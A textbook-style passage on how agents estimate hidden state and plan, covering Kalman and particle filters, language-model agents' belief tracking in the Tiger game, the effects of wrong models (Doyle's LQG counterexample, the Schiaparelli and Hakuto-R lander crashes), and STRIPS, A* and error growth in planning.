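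A Kalman filter represents a quantity such as position by a normal distribution, whose mean is the best estimate and whose variance measures the uncertainty. If a robot predicts that it is 10 metres along a corridor, with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a variance of 1 gives a reading of 12 metres, the filter moves the estimate by 4/(4 + 1) of the difference, to 11.6 metres, and reduces the variance to 0.8. When the world changes linearly and all the noise is normally distributed, this is exactly the Bayes filter. In other worlds, the Kalman filter discards the shape of the belief. For example, Kaelbling and colleagues' office robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A normal distribution fitted to this belief would have its only peak between the fifth and sixth floors, where the robot almost certainly is not.

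A particle filter can represent several peaks. It stores a sample of possible states, called particles, instead of a formula. At each step the program moves every particle at random according to the transition model, weights it by how likely the new percept is in that state, and usually draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. The filter misses any state that has no particle. For example, with 256 particles drawn independently, a state with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of being left out. Later evidence for that state then has no effect unless the random movement carries a particle there.

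An agent can also keep only a window of recent percepts and actions. Suppose a Tiger agent remembers only its last two sounds and hears "left, right, right". It will calculate a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the right, but including the first sound would lower this to 0.85. The agent will open the left-hand door when it should have listened again.

Golowich and colleagues found a condition on the sensors under which an agent that remembers only a window of recent steps still has a nearly correct belief about the state. For any two beliefs, the resulting percept probabilities must differ by at least a fraction γ of the difference between the beliefs, where a difference is the sum of the gaps between individual probabilities. If an agent forgets everything that happened more than t steps ago, gives every state the same probability at that point, and updates from there, its belief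 differs from the correct one by at most |S|(1 − γ⁴)^t on average, where |S| is the number of states. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. In a world of 100 states, a window of 143 steps then guarantees an average error below 0.01. This is a worst-case bound, so a much shorter window may be enough in practice.

The condition does not restrict how the world changes. Golowich and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because designers often cannot alter the world's behaviour but can install more or better sensors. Good sensors also make planning easier. Under this condition, finding a nearly optimal policy takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

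Even with informative sensors, the window may have to be very long in a large world. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) constructs a problem in which the sensors satisfy a similar condition, with differences measured in another way, but the effect of a wrong starting belief takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states to fade. The paper proposes instead that a single percept should be enough to guess the state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is one half, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is about 1 in 1,000. The agent cannot tell which guess was right, so the planner keeps a probability for how long ago the last correct one occurred, along with the recent actions and percepts. This summary is compact even when the correct belief depends on the whole history. A designer can also test sensors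 for this property efficiently, whereas finding the best γ for a given sensor is NP-hard.

A recurrent neural network replaces all these hand-designed summaries with a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step, the network computes new numbers from the old ones and the latest percept. Training tends to make the list keep distinctions that affected the network's reward. Other information may be lost, including facts that would matter only in situations that did not come up in training. The designer does not have to supply a transition or sensor model, but does not get a probability for each possible state.

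### Language-model agents and their logs

Most agents built on language models keep their memory as text. A program records each action and percept in a log, and the model reads the log before it chooses the next action. Unlike the substitutes above, the log is complete until it becomes too long for the model to read and the program has to cut or summarise it. A complete log contains enough information to calculate the belief state, but the agent still has to work out the current state from it each time it acts.

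Language models can often keep track of what the sensors do not show when the log is reliable. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested models on three tasks that require tracking several objects through a series of changes. GPT-4 and Llama 3, released in 2023 and 2024, could track the objects, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Older models understood the tasks and managed the first steps, but often failed after that. For tasks like these, a sufficiently capable model needs no memory beyond the text.

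Language models do not necessarily maintain a running estimate as they read. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal computations of models that had read descriptions of objects being put somewhere, moved or removed. The models gathered the relevant facts all at once, at the last token (a word or piece of a word), when the question was clear. Tang and colleagues found no state that the models updated with each change. The models handled removals by attaching a general "suppress" tag to the removed object. From this mechanism, Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of error that existing tests had missed, and the models made them.

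In both studies, the text states what happened, so the model only has to apply a series of known changes. This resembles the filter's prediction step without randomness. Tiger tests the other step, updating the belief from percepts, because nothing changes while the agent listens but the percepts are unreliable.

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that a log cannot replace a belief in such problems. First, different histories can justify the same belief. "Left" and "left, right, left" call for the same action in Tiger, but a language model may respond to them differently, just as it may when only the formatting changes. Second, the model has no stored probabilities to update, so it has to reconstruct them from the text at every step, which they consider unreliable.

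The Belief-State Engine, a separate program of fewer than 400 lines, runs the Bayes filter so that the language model doesn't have to do the estimation. At each step it gives the model the current probabilities as numbers, along with a fixed description of the task, and the model replies with an action. The model is not given the log, so its choice can depend on the history only through these probabilities. The operator can read them too, which makes it easier to tell whether a bad action came from a bad estimate or a bad choice.

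Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to compare the engine with six other agents. Two were conventional planning algorithms with no language model. The other four used the same language model as the engine: one reacted to the latest percept, one also reasoned step by step, one kept a full log and one kept a summary of its beliefs in its own words. Because of cost, they ran only the reactive agent and the one with the written summary. The engine and these two agents all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each played 40 games of Tiger, and a game ended when the agent opened a door.

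| Agent | What the model was given | Safe door | Average number of listens | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Latest sound | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |
| Written summary | Its own summary and the latest sound | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |
| Belief-State Engine | Exact probabilities | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | +3.06 |

The reactive agent and the one with the written summary opened a door on their first turn in every game, after hearing a single sound. Doing so scores −6.5 on average, and they scored somewhat lower through bad luck. The engine's agent usually listened again before opening a door. It succeeded 95% of the time, close to the 97% expected of an agent that always waits until it has heard two more sounds from one door than from the other.

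The comparison was uneven, however. The engine's probabilities included the 85% accuracy of the sounds, but the prompts for the other two agents never mentioned it, so those agents could not calculate that opening a door after one sound would lose on average. The agent with the written summary always acted at once, so it never had two sounds to combine, and the experiment did not test whether it could. The agent with a full log, the main target of the argument, did not play Tiger. A language model that knew the sounds were 85% accurate could in principle count them in its log, which is all that Tiger requires.

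The numbers are also uncertain. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the engine again for 25 games, it found the safe door in only 21, or 84%. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a language model given correct probabilities can often use them sensibly in a small game.

The same series included 25-game runs with each half of the filter switched off in turn. Without the correction step, the belief stayed at 50:50 and the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of the 25 games. Leaving out the prediction step did no harm, and the agent succeeded in 23 games, because the tiger never moves while the agent listens. An earlier version of the engine, published in February 2026, left out this step by mistake. Tiger could not have exposed the error, but the engine would have miscalculated its beliefs in any world that changes between percepts.

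Other researchers keep the belief in words but try to preserve the uncertainty. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) criticises several earlier agents whose written summaries record only the most likely state. Its own agent attaches an expression of confidence to each claim in the summary. One model writes the summary, another chooses actions from it, and reinforcement learning trains the two together. The Belief-State Engine needs a list of all possible states in advance, but this kind of text can describe situations where nobody could write such a list, such as a web-browsing task.

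The engine also needs a transition model and a sensor model, and in these tests it received correct ones from the game's specification. Chattopadhayay and Halder state that none of their guarantees hold if the models are wrong. Even with correct models, their theorem ensures only that the agent's choices depend on the belief, not that they are good.

Outside a game, someone has to supply the models or the agent has to learn them. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) uses a language model to help construct the models, and a particle filter then maintains the belief. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) starts from a language model's general knowledge and estimates the models from records of what an agent did and perceived.

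*Learning Stateful Predictive Knowledge From Experience* (2026) shows how an agent can learn the wrong lesson from such records. In its first experiment, a language model guided a character across ice with deadly pits, where a move could slip sideways. The model could see where the character was, so only the effects of its actions were uncertain. One version of the agent reviewed each whole attempt and wrote advice for the next. After a single lucky success, it sometimes concluded that a move always worked. Another version collected the results of moves from the same position over several attempts and discovered that the ice pushed the character to only one side. On new maps, the first version's performance fell by 33% and the second's by 16%.

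## When the internal picture is wrong

An agent with a wrong model can apply the Bayes filter correctly and still reach a wrong belief. The Tiger game shows how serious the consequences can be.

### Overrated hearing

Suppose the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, but its sensor model still contains the figure of 85%. After two sounds from the left, it calculates a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, and opening the right-hand door appears to be worth +6.7. The true probability is

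0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.78,

which makes opening the door worth about −15. Nothing in the belief itself reveals the problem, because a probability of 0.97 looks the same whether the sensor model is right or wrong.

The table shows how an agent does over many games if it assumes a certain accuracy and waits for the lead in sounds that would be best at that accuracy. Every reward counts equally.

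| True accuracy | Assumed accuracy | Lead required | Games in which it finds the tiger | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 2 | 3% | +1.1 |
| 85% | 65% | 5 | 0.02% | +0.3 |
| 65% | 65% | 5 | 4% | −0.6 |
| 65% | 85% | 2 | 22% | −3.9 |

The agent that overrates its hearing does worse than one that never opens a door and only listens, which would get −1 per step. Underrating the sensor does much less harm here, since it only makes the agent listen longer than necessary. But that depends on the payoffs, and for a car that has to brake in time, waiting for more evidence could be the worse mistake.

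The agent could discover its error by counting how often the sounds disagree. If it assumes 85% accuracy, it should expect the first two sounds of a game to disagree 25.5% of the time, but at the real accuracy of 65% they disagree 45.5% of the time. The belief state doesn't record these disagreements, because one sound from each side returns it to its starting value of 0.5. A belief state is a sufficient summary of the past only if the models are correct, and the evidence that they are wrong may be in the details the summary leaves out.

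A false reading can also corrupt an estimate, and so can an earlier mistake, because each update starts from the previous belief. Good sensors usually correct old mistakes over time, but not if the agent has given the true state a probability of zero. The correction step multiplies that probability, so it stays at zero.

### Doyle's theorem

In the Tiger problem, an agent does badly if its sensor model has a large error. In a feedback loop, where an agent keeps measuring and correcting the same quantity, even a tiny error in the model of its own actions can be disastrous.

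Control engineers describe many such loops with a linear-quadratic regulator. The state changes linearly, and the goal is to minimize the sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. If the controller receives the whole state, the best rule is to multiply each part of it by a fixed number, add the results, and send the total to the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out the command).

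An actuator is never exactly as strong as its specification. The gain margin is the range over which its strength can differ from the assumed value before the loop becomes unstable and deviations grow instead of dying away. A regulator with one actuator and a full view of the state has a large guaranteed margin. In theory, the loop stays stable even if the actuator is half as strong as the designer assumed, or stronger by any amount.

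When the state is hidden, the standard design uses a Kalman filter to estimate it and applies the same multipliers to the estimate. This linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is optimal if the model is correct. In the 1970s it was an open question whether it kept any of the regulator's guaranteed margin. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed with a small counterexample that it has no guaranteed margin.

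His example has a state of two numbers, one actuator and one sensor. Let f measure how strongly the regulator reacts to the estimated state, and d how strongly the filter reacts to new readings. Let m be the actuator's true strength divided by its strength in the filter's model, so that m = 1 means the model is right. The loop can be stable only if

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

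With d = f = 10, the first condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must be above 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must be below 1.01. The loop therefore fails if the actuator is 1% stronger or 8% weaker than the model assumes. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test puts the lower limit closer to 7%. A regulator with the same f that observes the full state would be stable for any m above 0.2. If d and f are both 100, an actuator that is 0.01% too strong destabilises the loop.

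The trouble comes from the filter's prediction step, which assumes m = 1 when it calculates the effect of each command. If the actual effect is slightly larger, the estimate is slightly wrong, the regulator reacts to it, and the next command adds to the error. Large values of d and f amplify the error on each pass. Doyle noted that d and f become large when designers penalise control effort less or assume more random disturbance, and that engineers often made these changes hoping to make their controllers less sensitive.

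The theorem means that designers have to test the margin of each LQG controller, not that every one is fragile. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a version of the example that runs in discrete time steps, as a digital controller does. This version tolerates a gain increase of only 0.07% and a decrease of about 2%. Doyle's system is unstable without a controller, like a pencil balanced on its point, but small margins can also occur in systems that are stable without one.

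Robust control grew partly out of this problem. One early remedy, loop transfer recovery, adds fictitious noise to the filter's model at the point where the commands enter, as if the actuator were unreliable. In Doyle's system with f at about 4.2, a little of this noise gives a stable range from 0.91 to 1.08 times the assumed strength. Raising the noise intensity to a million widens the range to between 0.52 and 6.05, but the filter then follows its sensor much more closely, so more of the sensor's noise reaches the actuator. The noise's placement also matters. The disturbance in Doyle's original example affects both parts of the state directly, and assuming more of it narrows the stable range.

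Later methods account for model error in the design from the start. H-infinity control minimises the worst effect disturbances can have, whereas LQG minimises the average cost. μ analysis calculates how large a specified set of model errors can become before the loop fails, and DK synthesis alternates between this analysis and redesigning the controller. These methods usually give up some performance under the expected conditions, and they protect only against the kinds of error the designer has specified.

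### Schiaparelli: a wrong attitude

On 19 October 2016, Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), hit the surface of Mars at about 150 metres per second. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) sets out the findings of the inquiry board, which reconstructed the descent from data the lander sent on the way down.

Schiaparelli's gyroscopes measured how fast the lander was turning, and its computer added up the turns to estimate the lander's attitude, the direction it was pointing. A sun sensor provided the starting value before the lander entered the atmosphere. After that, the estimate depended on the gyroscopes.

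The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing back and forth about two and a half times a second. On one axis it turned faster than the gyroscopes could measure. The measuring unit set a saturation flag, and while the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's attitude as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), this lasted about one second. The lander was swinging both ways during that second, but the estimated attitude kept turning in one direction and ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, so that the lander was almost upside down in the software's estimate.

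The engineers had believed the flag would stay set for only 15 milliseconds. At the same rate of turn, that would have caused an error of about 2.5 degrees, and the board thought the landing would then probably have succeeded.

The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally under its parachute, but with the wrong attitude in its memory. The radar came on just under a minute after the parachute opened. It measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 5 kilometres would become an altitude of −4.8 kilometres.

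The software checked the radar against the gyroscope-based estimate, and the check failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only radar faults as a cause of such a failure. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar. So after the time limit, the software used the radar data anyway, still combined with the wrong attitude.

Schiaparelli's computer then followed its rules correctly for the altitude it had estimated. It released the parachute because the estimated altitude was below the limit. It fired the thrusters, then shut them down as soon as it could because the lander's estimated energy, which depends on height and speed, was also below its limit. The thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of about 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the computer switched on the systems meant for the ground. Schiaparelli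 was still about 3.7 kilometres up and fell to the surface.

The lander had enough information to detect the error. An altitude below ground is impossible, and a lander that was nearly upside down could not have been receiving radar echoes from the surface. The board thought the lander might still have landed safely if its software had used the radar to work out which way was down.

The wrong estimate came from mistakes made long before the flight. ESA's contractors had tested the descent with Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly varied conditions, but their parachute model left out how a canopy's area pulses at supersonic speed. When NASA ran a more detailed model after the crash, the gyroscopes saturated in many cases. Even the original simulations had shown that turning rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but nobody did a worst-case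 analysis, and nobody tested the unit's behaviour in saturation after its delivery.

### Hakuto-R: a correct reading rejected

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The spacecraft slowed down as planned, reached an upright position and descended at less than 1 metre per second. Its software estimated that the spacecraft had reached the surface when it was still about 5 kilometres up. The spacecraft continued its slow descent until it ran out of fuel and fell.

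ispace (2023) traced the error to the moment when the spacecraft flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres. The measured altitude rose sharply, as it should have. But the gap between the measurement and the software's own estimate was now larger than the designers had allowed for, so the software classified the altimeter as faulty and ignored its readings from then on. The designers had included this test to protect the spacecraft from a real altimeter fault.

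The company had changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the ground along the new route. According to Mehta's *Moon Monday #129*, which cites ispace's press briefing, the company had tested the landing extensively for the earlier site, which was on a plain, and chose the final site, inside Atlas crater, only about a month before the launch in December 2022.

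In both accidents, the instrument that measured the distance to the ground was working, but the software's estimate was wrong. The two landers' software handled surprising data in opposite ways. Schiaparelli's let a second of misleading gyroscope data change its estimate without any check, while Hakuto-R's rejected readings that would have corrected it.

### Testing the gap

Hakuto-R's test was a version of a common defence. A Kalman filter predicts each reading before it arrives, so a program can compare the two and reject a reading that is too far from the prediction. The allowed gap depends on how uncertain the prediction and the sensor are. The usual test divides the square of the gap by the gap's predicted variance.

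The robot in the earlier example estimates that it is 10 metres along a corridor, with a variance of 4, and gets a reading of 12 metres from a sensor with a variance of 1. The gap is 2 metres and its expected variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so the score is 2²/5 = 0.8. If the model is right and the noise is normally distributed, 95% of valid readings score below 3.84. A program that uses 3.84 as its threshold therefore accepts the reading.

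Suppose the filter has become overconfident and gives its estimate a variance of only 0.04. The same reading then scores 2²/1.04 = 3.85, and the program rejects it. Even if the program had accepted it, the estimate would have moved by only 8 centimetres. The test therefore works worst when the agent most needs correcting, because good readings look like faults when the estimate is wrong and its variance is too small.

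The threshold also has to balance false alarms against missed faults. At ten readings a second, a program with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects about 30 good readings a minute. Raising the threshold to 10.83 reduces this to fewer than one a minute, but in the corridor example the program would then accept gaps of up to 7.4 metres instead of 4.4.

*Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a survey of fault detection, explains that testing readings over a window of time can catch more faults with fewer false alarms than testing one reading at a time, especially when a fault develops gradually. Suppose a fault shifts every gap by one standard deviation. A test of one reading with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect it about 17% of the time. Adding up the scores of 20 readings raises this to nearly 80% at the same false-alarm rate.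 However, the program has to wait for those 20 readings, and by then the fault may already have affected the estimate.

*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) identifies a less obvious problem. Many programs adjust their noise settings based on the size of past gaps. If they use only readings that passed the test, they miss the largest gaps and underestimate the noise. With one sensor and a threshold of 3.84, the accepted gaps have a variance 24% below the true figure. A program that shrinks its expected variance to match will then reject about 9% of valid readings instead of 5%, and about 11% if it repeats the adjustment. This happens even when the sensor and the original model are perfect. Or's remedy is to divide the average score by a known correction factor, 0.76 in this case, before comparing it with its expected value.

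Accurate readings can also cause errors if they arrive late. If a vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second and its camera takes a fifth of a second to process an image, the vehicle will have moved 4 metres by the time the result is ready. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that a program that ignores such delays may reject an accurate measurement. If it keeps accepting late measurements as current, the errors can build up until the estimate is useless.

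Engineers have used the method successfully despite these difficulties. The NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) reports that extended Kalman filters, a version for nonlinear systems, flew on dozens of early crewed missions, well over a hundred Space Shuttle flights and many robotic missions, and that nobody has ever attributed a failure to them. It recommends letting operators override the gap test for each type of measurement. This is sensible for a spacecraft in orbit, but a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could have helped Schiaparelli during its descent.

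### Other defences and their costs

Plausibility checks compare an estimate with facts that should hold whatever the sensors report. Tolker-Nielsen's recommendations include checking that the altitude is not negative, that a descending lander does not accelerate faster than gravity allows, and that the altitude does not change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. Such checks need little computation, but some rest on safer assumptions than others. A lander above the surface never has a negative altitude, while a general limit on sudden changes is close to the rule that caused Hakuto-R's error at the crater rim.

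An agent that detects an error in its internal picture also needs a useful way to respond. The Schiaparelli Mars lander's software detected that its radar and attitude data disagreed, but its only planned response was to use both. The inquiry board wanted backup modes that could attempt a landing with degraded data. Engineers must write and test software for each extra mode, even though it will seldom be used.

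Redundant sensors can catch faults that a single sensor can't reveal. Two sensors are enough to show that something is wrong, which is how the revised MCAS uses its pair, and with three a program can usually outvote one that fails. Extra sensors add weight and cost, and Schiaparelli's team had given up redundant electronics when money ran short. A second gyroscope of the same type would probably not have helped, because the rapid swinging was real and would have saturated both. A different kind of instrument would have been more useful, and the lander already had accelerometers, from which the inquiry board reconstructed its rotation.

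ispace's next attempt shows why its designers had been right to worry about the altimeter. Its second lander crashed on 6 June 2025, and ispace (2025) found that the laser range finder had been late in delivering valid measurements, so the lander could not slow down enough. The company ruled out a software error. It estimated that choosing new landing sensors and expanding its tests would add up to 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions. According to *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025), the software changes made after the first crash had worked.

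Designers can also make the filter assume more uncertainty than it calculates. In a nonlinear system, a Kalman filter's variance may shrink faster than its real errors, so it begins to ignore new readings. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend underweighting, which reduces the filter's response to readings while its uncertainty is large, so that its variance doesn't fall too quickly. They also recommend estimating the sensor's bias, its constant or slowly changing error, as part of the state. But a bias modeled as constant can become out of date, and one modeled as drifting freely may grow without limit when no readings arrive.

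Inflating an agent's uncertainty makes it slower to draw conclusions. In the Tiger table, the agent that underrates its good hearing almost never meets the tiger, but it earns less than a third of what it could. Loop transfer recovery shows that the extra uncertainty also has to go in the right part of the model.

A program can reset an estimate that is badly wrong, but a full restart discards good information along with the bad, and the agent may not have time to recover. Carpenter and D'Souza suggest two ways to reset without losing everything. The program can keep the current estimate but restore a large variance, so that new readings influence the estimate again, or it can restart from a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered since the beginning.

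Automatic resets can themselves be dangerous. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) describes a spacecraft that NASA lost one day after its launch in February 2025. A voltage limit in its software was too low and set off a protective response four times, although the voltage was never too high. An engineer had worked out the correct limit before the launch, but nobody put it into the software. The false alarms, together with power resets and reboots, made it harder to deal with another software mistake, a wrong sign that turned the solar panels away from the Sun. The board concluded that the team could have recovered from any one of the problems, given enough time, but not from all of them together. Although the limit protected hardware rather than a state estimate, it had the same weakness as a gap test with a badly chosen threshold.

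### Why no fixed threshold would have saved both landers

A looser threshold would have let Hakuto-R accept the sudden 3-kilometre change at the crater rim. It would also have let a broken altimeter throw the estimate off by 3 kilometres, which the test was meant to prevent.

Changing the threshold on Schiaparelli's radar check would not have helped. The check had already detected the disagreement. With a stricter threshold, it would have kept failing until the time limit, and with a looser one, the software would have combined the radar data with the wrong attitude even sooner. The software needed to reject the misleading extreme reading earlier, when the gyroscopes saturated, whereas Hakuto-R's software needed to accept an extreme reading.

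A gap between the prediction and the reading doesn't show which of them is wrong, so the program needs other evidence to decide. A map of the ground along Hakuto-R's route would have predicted the jump in altitude, and the radar echoes showed that Schiaparelli was not upside down.

One way to use such evidence is to include possible faults in the state, so that the filter calculates how likely each fault is along with everything else. Suppose a Tiger agent considers it equally likely that its hearing is 85% or 65% accurate. After two sounds from the left, it calculates

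(0.85² + 0.65²) / (0.85² + 0.15² + 0.65² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.89

for the probability that the tiger is on the left. This is just below the 0.9 needed to open the door, so the agent listens again. A third sound from the left raises the probability to 0.95, and it opens the right-hand door. If it keeps its estimate of its own hearing from one game to the next, it can also learn which figure is right. After 20 games in which the first two sounds disagreed nine times, those pairs alone would make 65% about six times as likely as 85%.

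This agent has twice as many states to track as the original. With ten sensors that can each be working or broken, the number of states is multiplied by 1,024, so designers usually consider only one or two faults at a time. They also have to anticipate the faults. Schiaparelli's engineers believed that the saturation flag would last 15 milliseconds, so they would have had little reason to include a flag that lasted a second.

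## Choosing actions by searching for a goal

A goal-based agent decides what to do while it is running, whereas engineers decided before launch what the Schiaparelli lander should do at each estimated altitude. The agent's designer gives it a starting state, a list of possible actions and a test for whether a state meets the goal. The agent then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

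### A planning problem in STRIPS notation

The standard way of writing such problems comes from STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), the planning program for a robot called Shakey. The institute worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972, according to *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984). Shakey was a cart with touch sensors, a range-finder and a television camera, and it rolled between rooms and pushed boxes around.

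In STRIPS, a state is a list of true statements. Each action has preconditions that must be true before the robot can carry it out, a delete list of statements that stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains the notation with a small example. Door D1 connects rooms R1 and R2, and door D2 connects R2 and R3. The robot is in R1, the only box is in R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. The robot has two kinds of action.

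| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through door d from room x to room y | Robot in x; d connects x and y | Robot's old location | Robot in y |
| Push box b through door d from x to y | Robot in x; b in x; d connects x and y | Old locations of robot and b | Robot in y; b in y |

STRIPS works backwards from the goal. No box is in R1, so the program looks for an action whose add list would put one there, and finds the action of pushing the box into R1. Its preconditions require the robot to be in R2 with the box. Going through D1 would put the robot there, and the preconditions for that action already hold. The program can now calculate the result of each action:

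```
start:                       robot in R1, box in R2
go through D1 to R2:         robot in R2, box in R2
push box through D1 to R1:   robot in R1, box in R1   (goal)
```

The doors appear in the actions' preconditions but not in their delete or add lists, so the program assumes that they stay as they were. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, use the name "STRIPS assumption" for the rule that an action changes only what its lists mention. The rule saves a great deal of work. An earlier planner by their colleague Cordell Green described actions in pure logic and needed extra statements for everything an action left unchanged, such as the fact that boxes stay where they are when the robot drives off. But the assumption can be wrong. If a small box is on top of the one that Shakey pushes out of R2, STRIPS will still record the small box as being in R2 unless the designer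 allowed for this case.

### How search grows and how a heuristic cuts it

A simpler planner could work forwards and try every possible action in every state. This is easy in the box problem. The only possible action at the start is to go to R2. From there, the robot can leave by either door, with or without the box, and one of these four actions reaches the goal.

Searching quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. If b actions are possible at each step, there are b^d sequences of d steps. With ten actions and 20 steps there are 10^20 sequences, and a computer that checked a million of them per second would need about three million years. Many sequences lead to the same state, so a program can save time by remembering which states it has reached. But the number of states also grows fast. A robot and ten boxes can be spread over ten rooms in 10^11 ways. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*,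 rejected the forward method because it would produce too large a tree of possible worlds, so their program considers only actions relevant to the goal.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. No known method is fast on every such problem, but a planner can solve many of them quickly by using a heuristic, an easily computed estimate of how far a state is from the goal. If a heuristic leaves only two of the ten actions worth trying at each step, the number of sequences falls from 10^20 to 2^20, or about a million, which the same computer could check in a second.

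The best-known method that uses a heuristic, A* (pronounced "A star"), also came out of the Shakey project. For each state n that it reaches, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of getting to n from the start and h(n) is the estimated cost of getting from n to the goal. It always continues from the state with the lowest total. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the first complete route that A* selects is a cheapest one.

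Suppose a robot on an open grid wants to reach a square ten steps to the east. A search without a heuristic spreads out in all directions and may have to explore all 181 squares within nine steps of the start. A* can use the number of grid steps to the goal, ignoring obstacles, as its estimate. Every square off the direct line then has a higher estimated total distance, so A* explores only ten squares. If a wall is in the way, the estimate is too low and A* explores more squares.

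The designer doesn't always have to invent the heuristic. FF, a planner that Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, calculates its own by planning in a simplified world where actions add statements but never delete any. In the box problem, once the robot is in R2, FF would compare the four possible next states. Pushing the box into R1 leaves an estimated distance of zero, and each of the other three actions leaves a distance of two. These estimates are quick to compute, but they can miss the harm in an action such as using up the robot's only key, because the simplified world never deletes the statement that the robot has the key.

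### What the agent gains and what it depends on

If someone wants the box in R3 instead of R1, they only have to change the goal. The two action descriptions stay correct because the effects of an action don't depend on the goal, so STRIPS can use them to find the new plan, which is to go to R2 and push the box through D2. A model-based reflex agent would need new rules, because in the same state (robot and box both in R2) it should now push the box the other way.

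This flexibility makes the agent slower to act, because it has to search first, and the world may change in the meantime. STRIPS did not account for this, since its model included only changes made by the robot's own actions. The plan also depends on the model's accuracy. If D1 is too narrow for the box and the action's preconditions don't mention width, STRIPS will produce the same plan and the robot will get stuck.

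The agent also depends on its starting estimate. If the box is really in R3, the plan will fail at the second step, however accurate the action descriptions are. If the agent's belief state correctly assigns an 80% probability to the box being in R2, a plan made only for that case can't be expected to succeed more than 80% of the time.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Even with the right starting state, small chances of failure add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 20 necessary steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success. An agent that carries out the plan blindly will complete it with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. To raise that to 90%, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

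The result changes a great deal if the agent can see that a step has failed and try again. It then needs an average of 1/0.95 attempts per step, or 20/0.95 ≈ 21 attempts in total. How much this helps depends on how a failure changes the world.

| After a failed step | Chance of finishing | Average attempts when it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't notice | 36% | 20 |
| It notices and repeats the step | 100% | 21 |
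| It notices but has to start the plan again | 100% | 36 |
| It notices and repeats the step, but one failure in five is irreversible | 81% | 21 |

These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable for a gripper that sometimes slips. But if the door is locked, every attempt to push a box through it will fail, and the agent needs a different plan.

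### How a small error in the model grows

In that calculation the agent knew what each action was supposed to do and could fail only by chance. If the model is slightly wrong, its forecast errors also build up over time. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002.

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most δ. The agent acts for H steps, gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and knows the rewards exactly. Then for any fixed policy,

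|forecast total − true expected total| ≤ δH(H − 1)/2.

The bound comes from comparing the model and the real world as they run from the same state. At each step, they diverge with probability at most δ. If they diverge after step t, the model's predictions may be wrong for all the remaining rewards, which add up to at most H − t. Multiplying each of these possible errors by δ and adding them gives δ(H − 1) + δ(H − 2) + … + δ, which equals the bound.

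With an error of 1% per step, the forecast for 10 steps can be wrong by at most 0.45 out of 10. The limit is 1.9 out of 20 for 20 steps and 7.8 out of 40 for 40 steps, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the possible error. If only reaching the goal at the end counts, the possible error grows more slowly. The forecast chance of success after H steps can then be wrong by at most Hδ, where δ is the error per step. For 20 steps, that is 20 percentage points.

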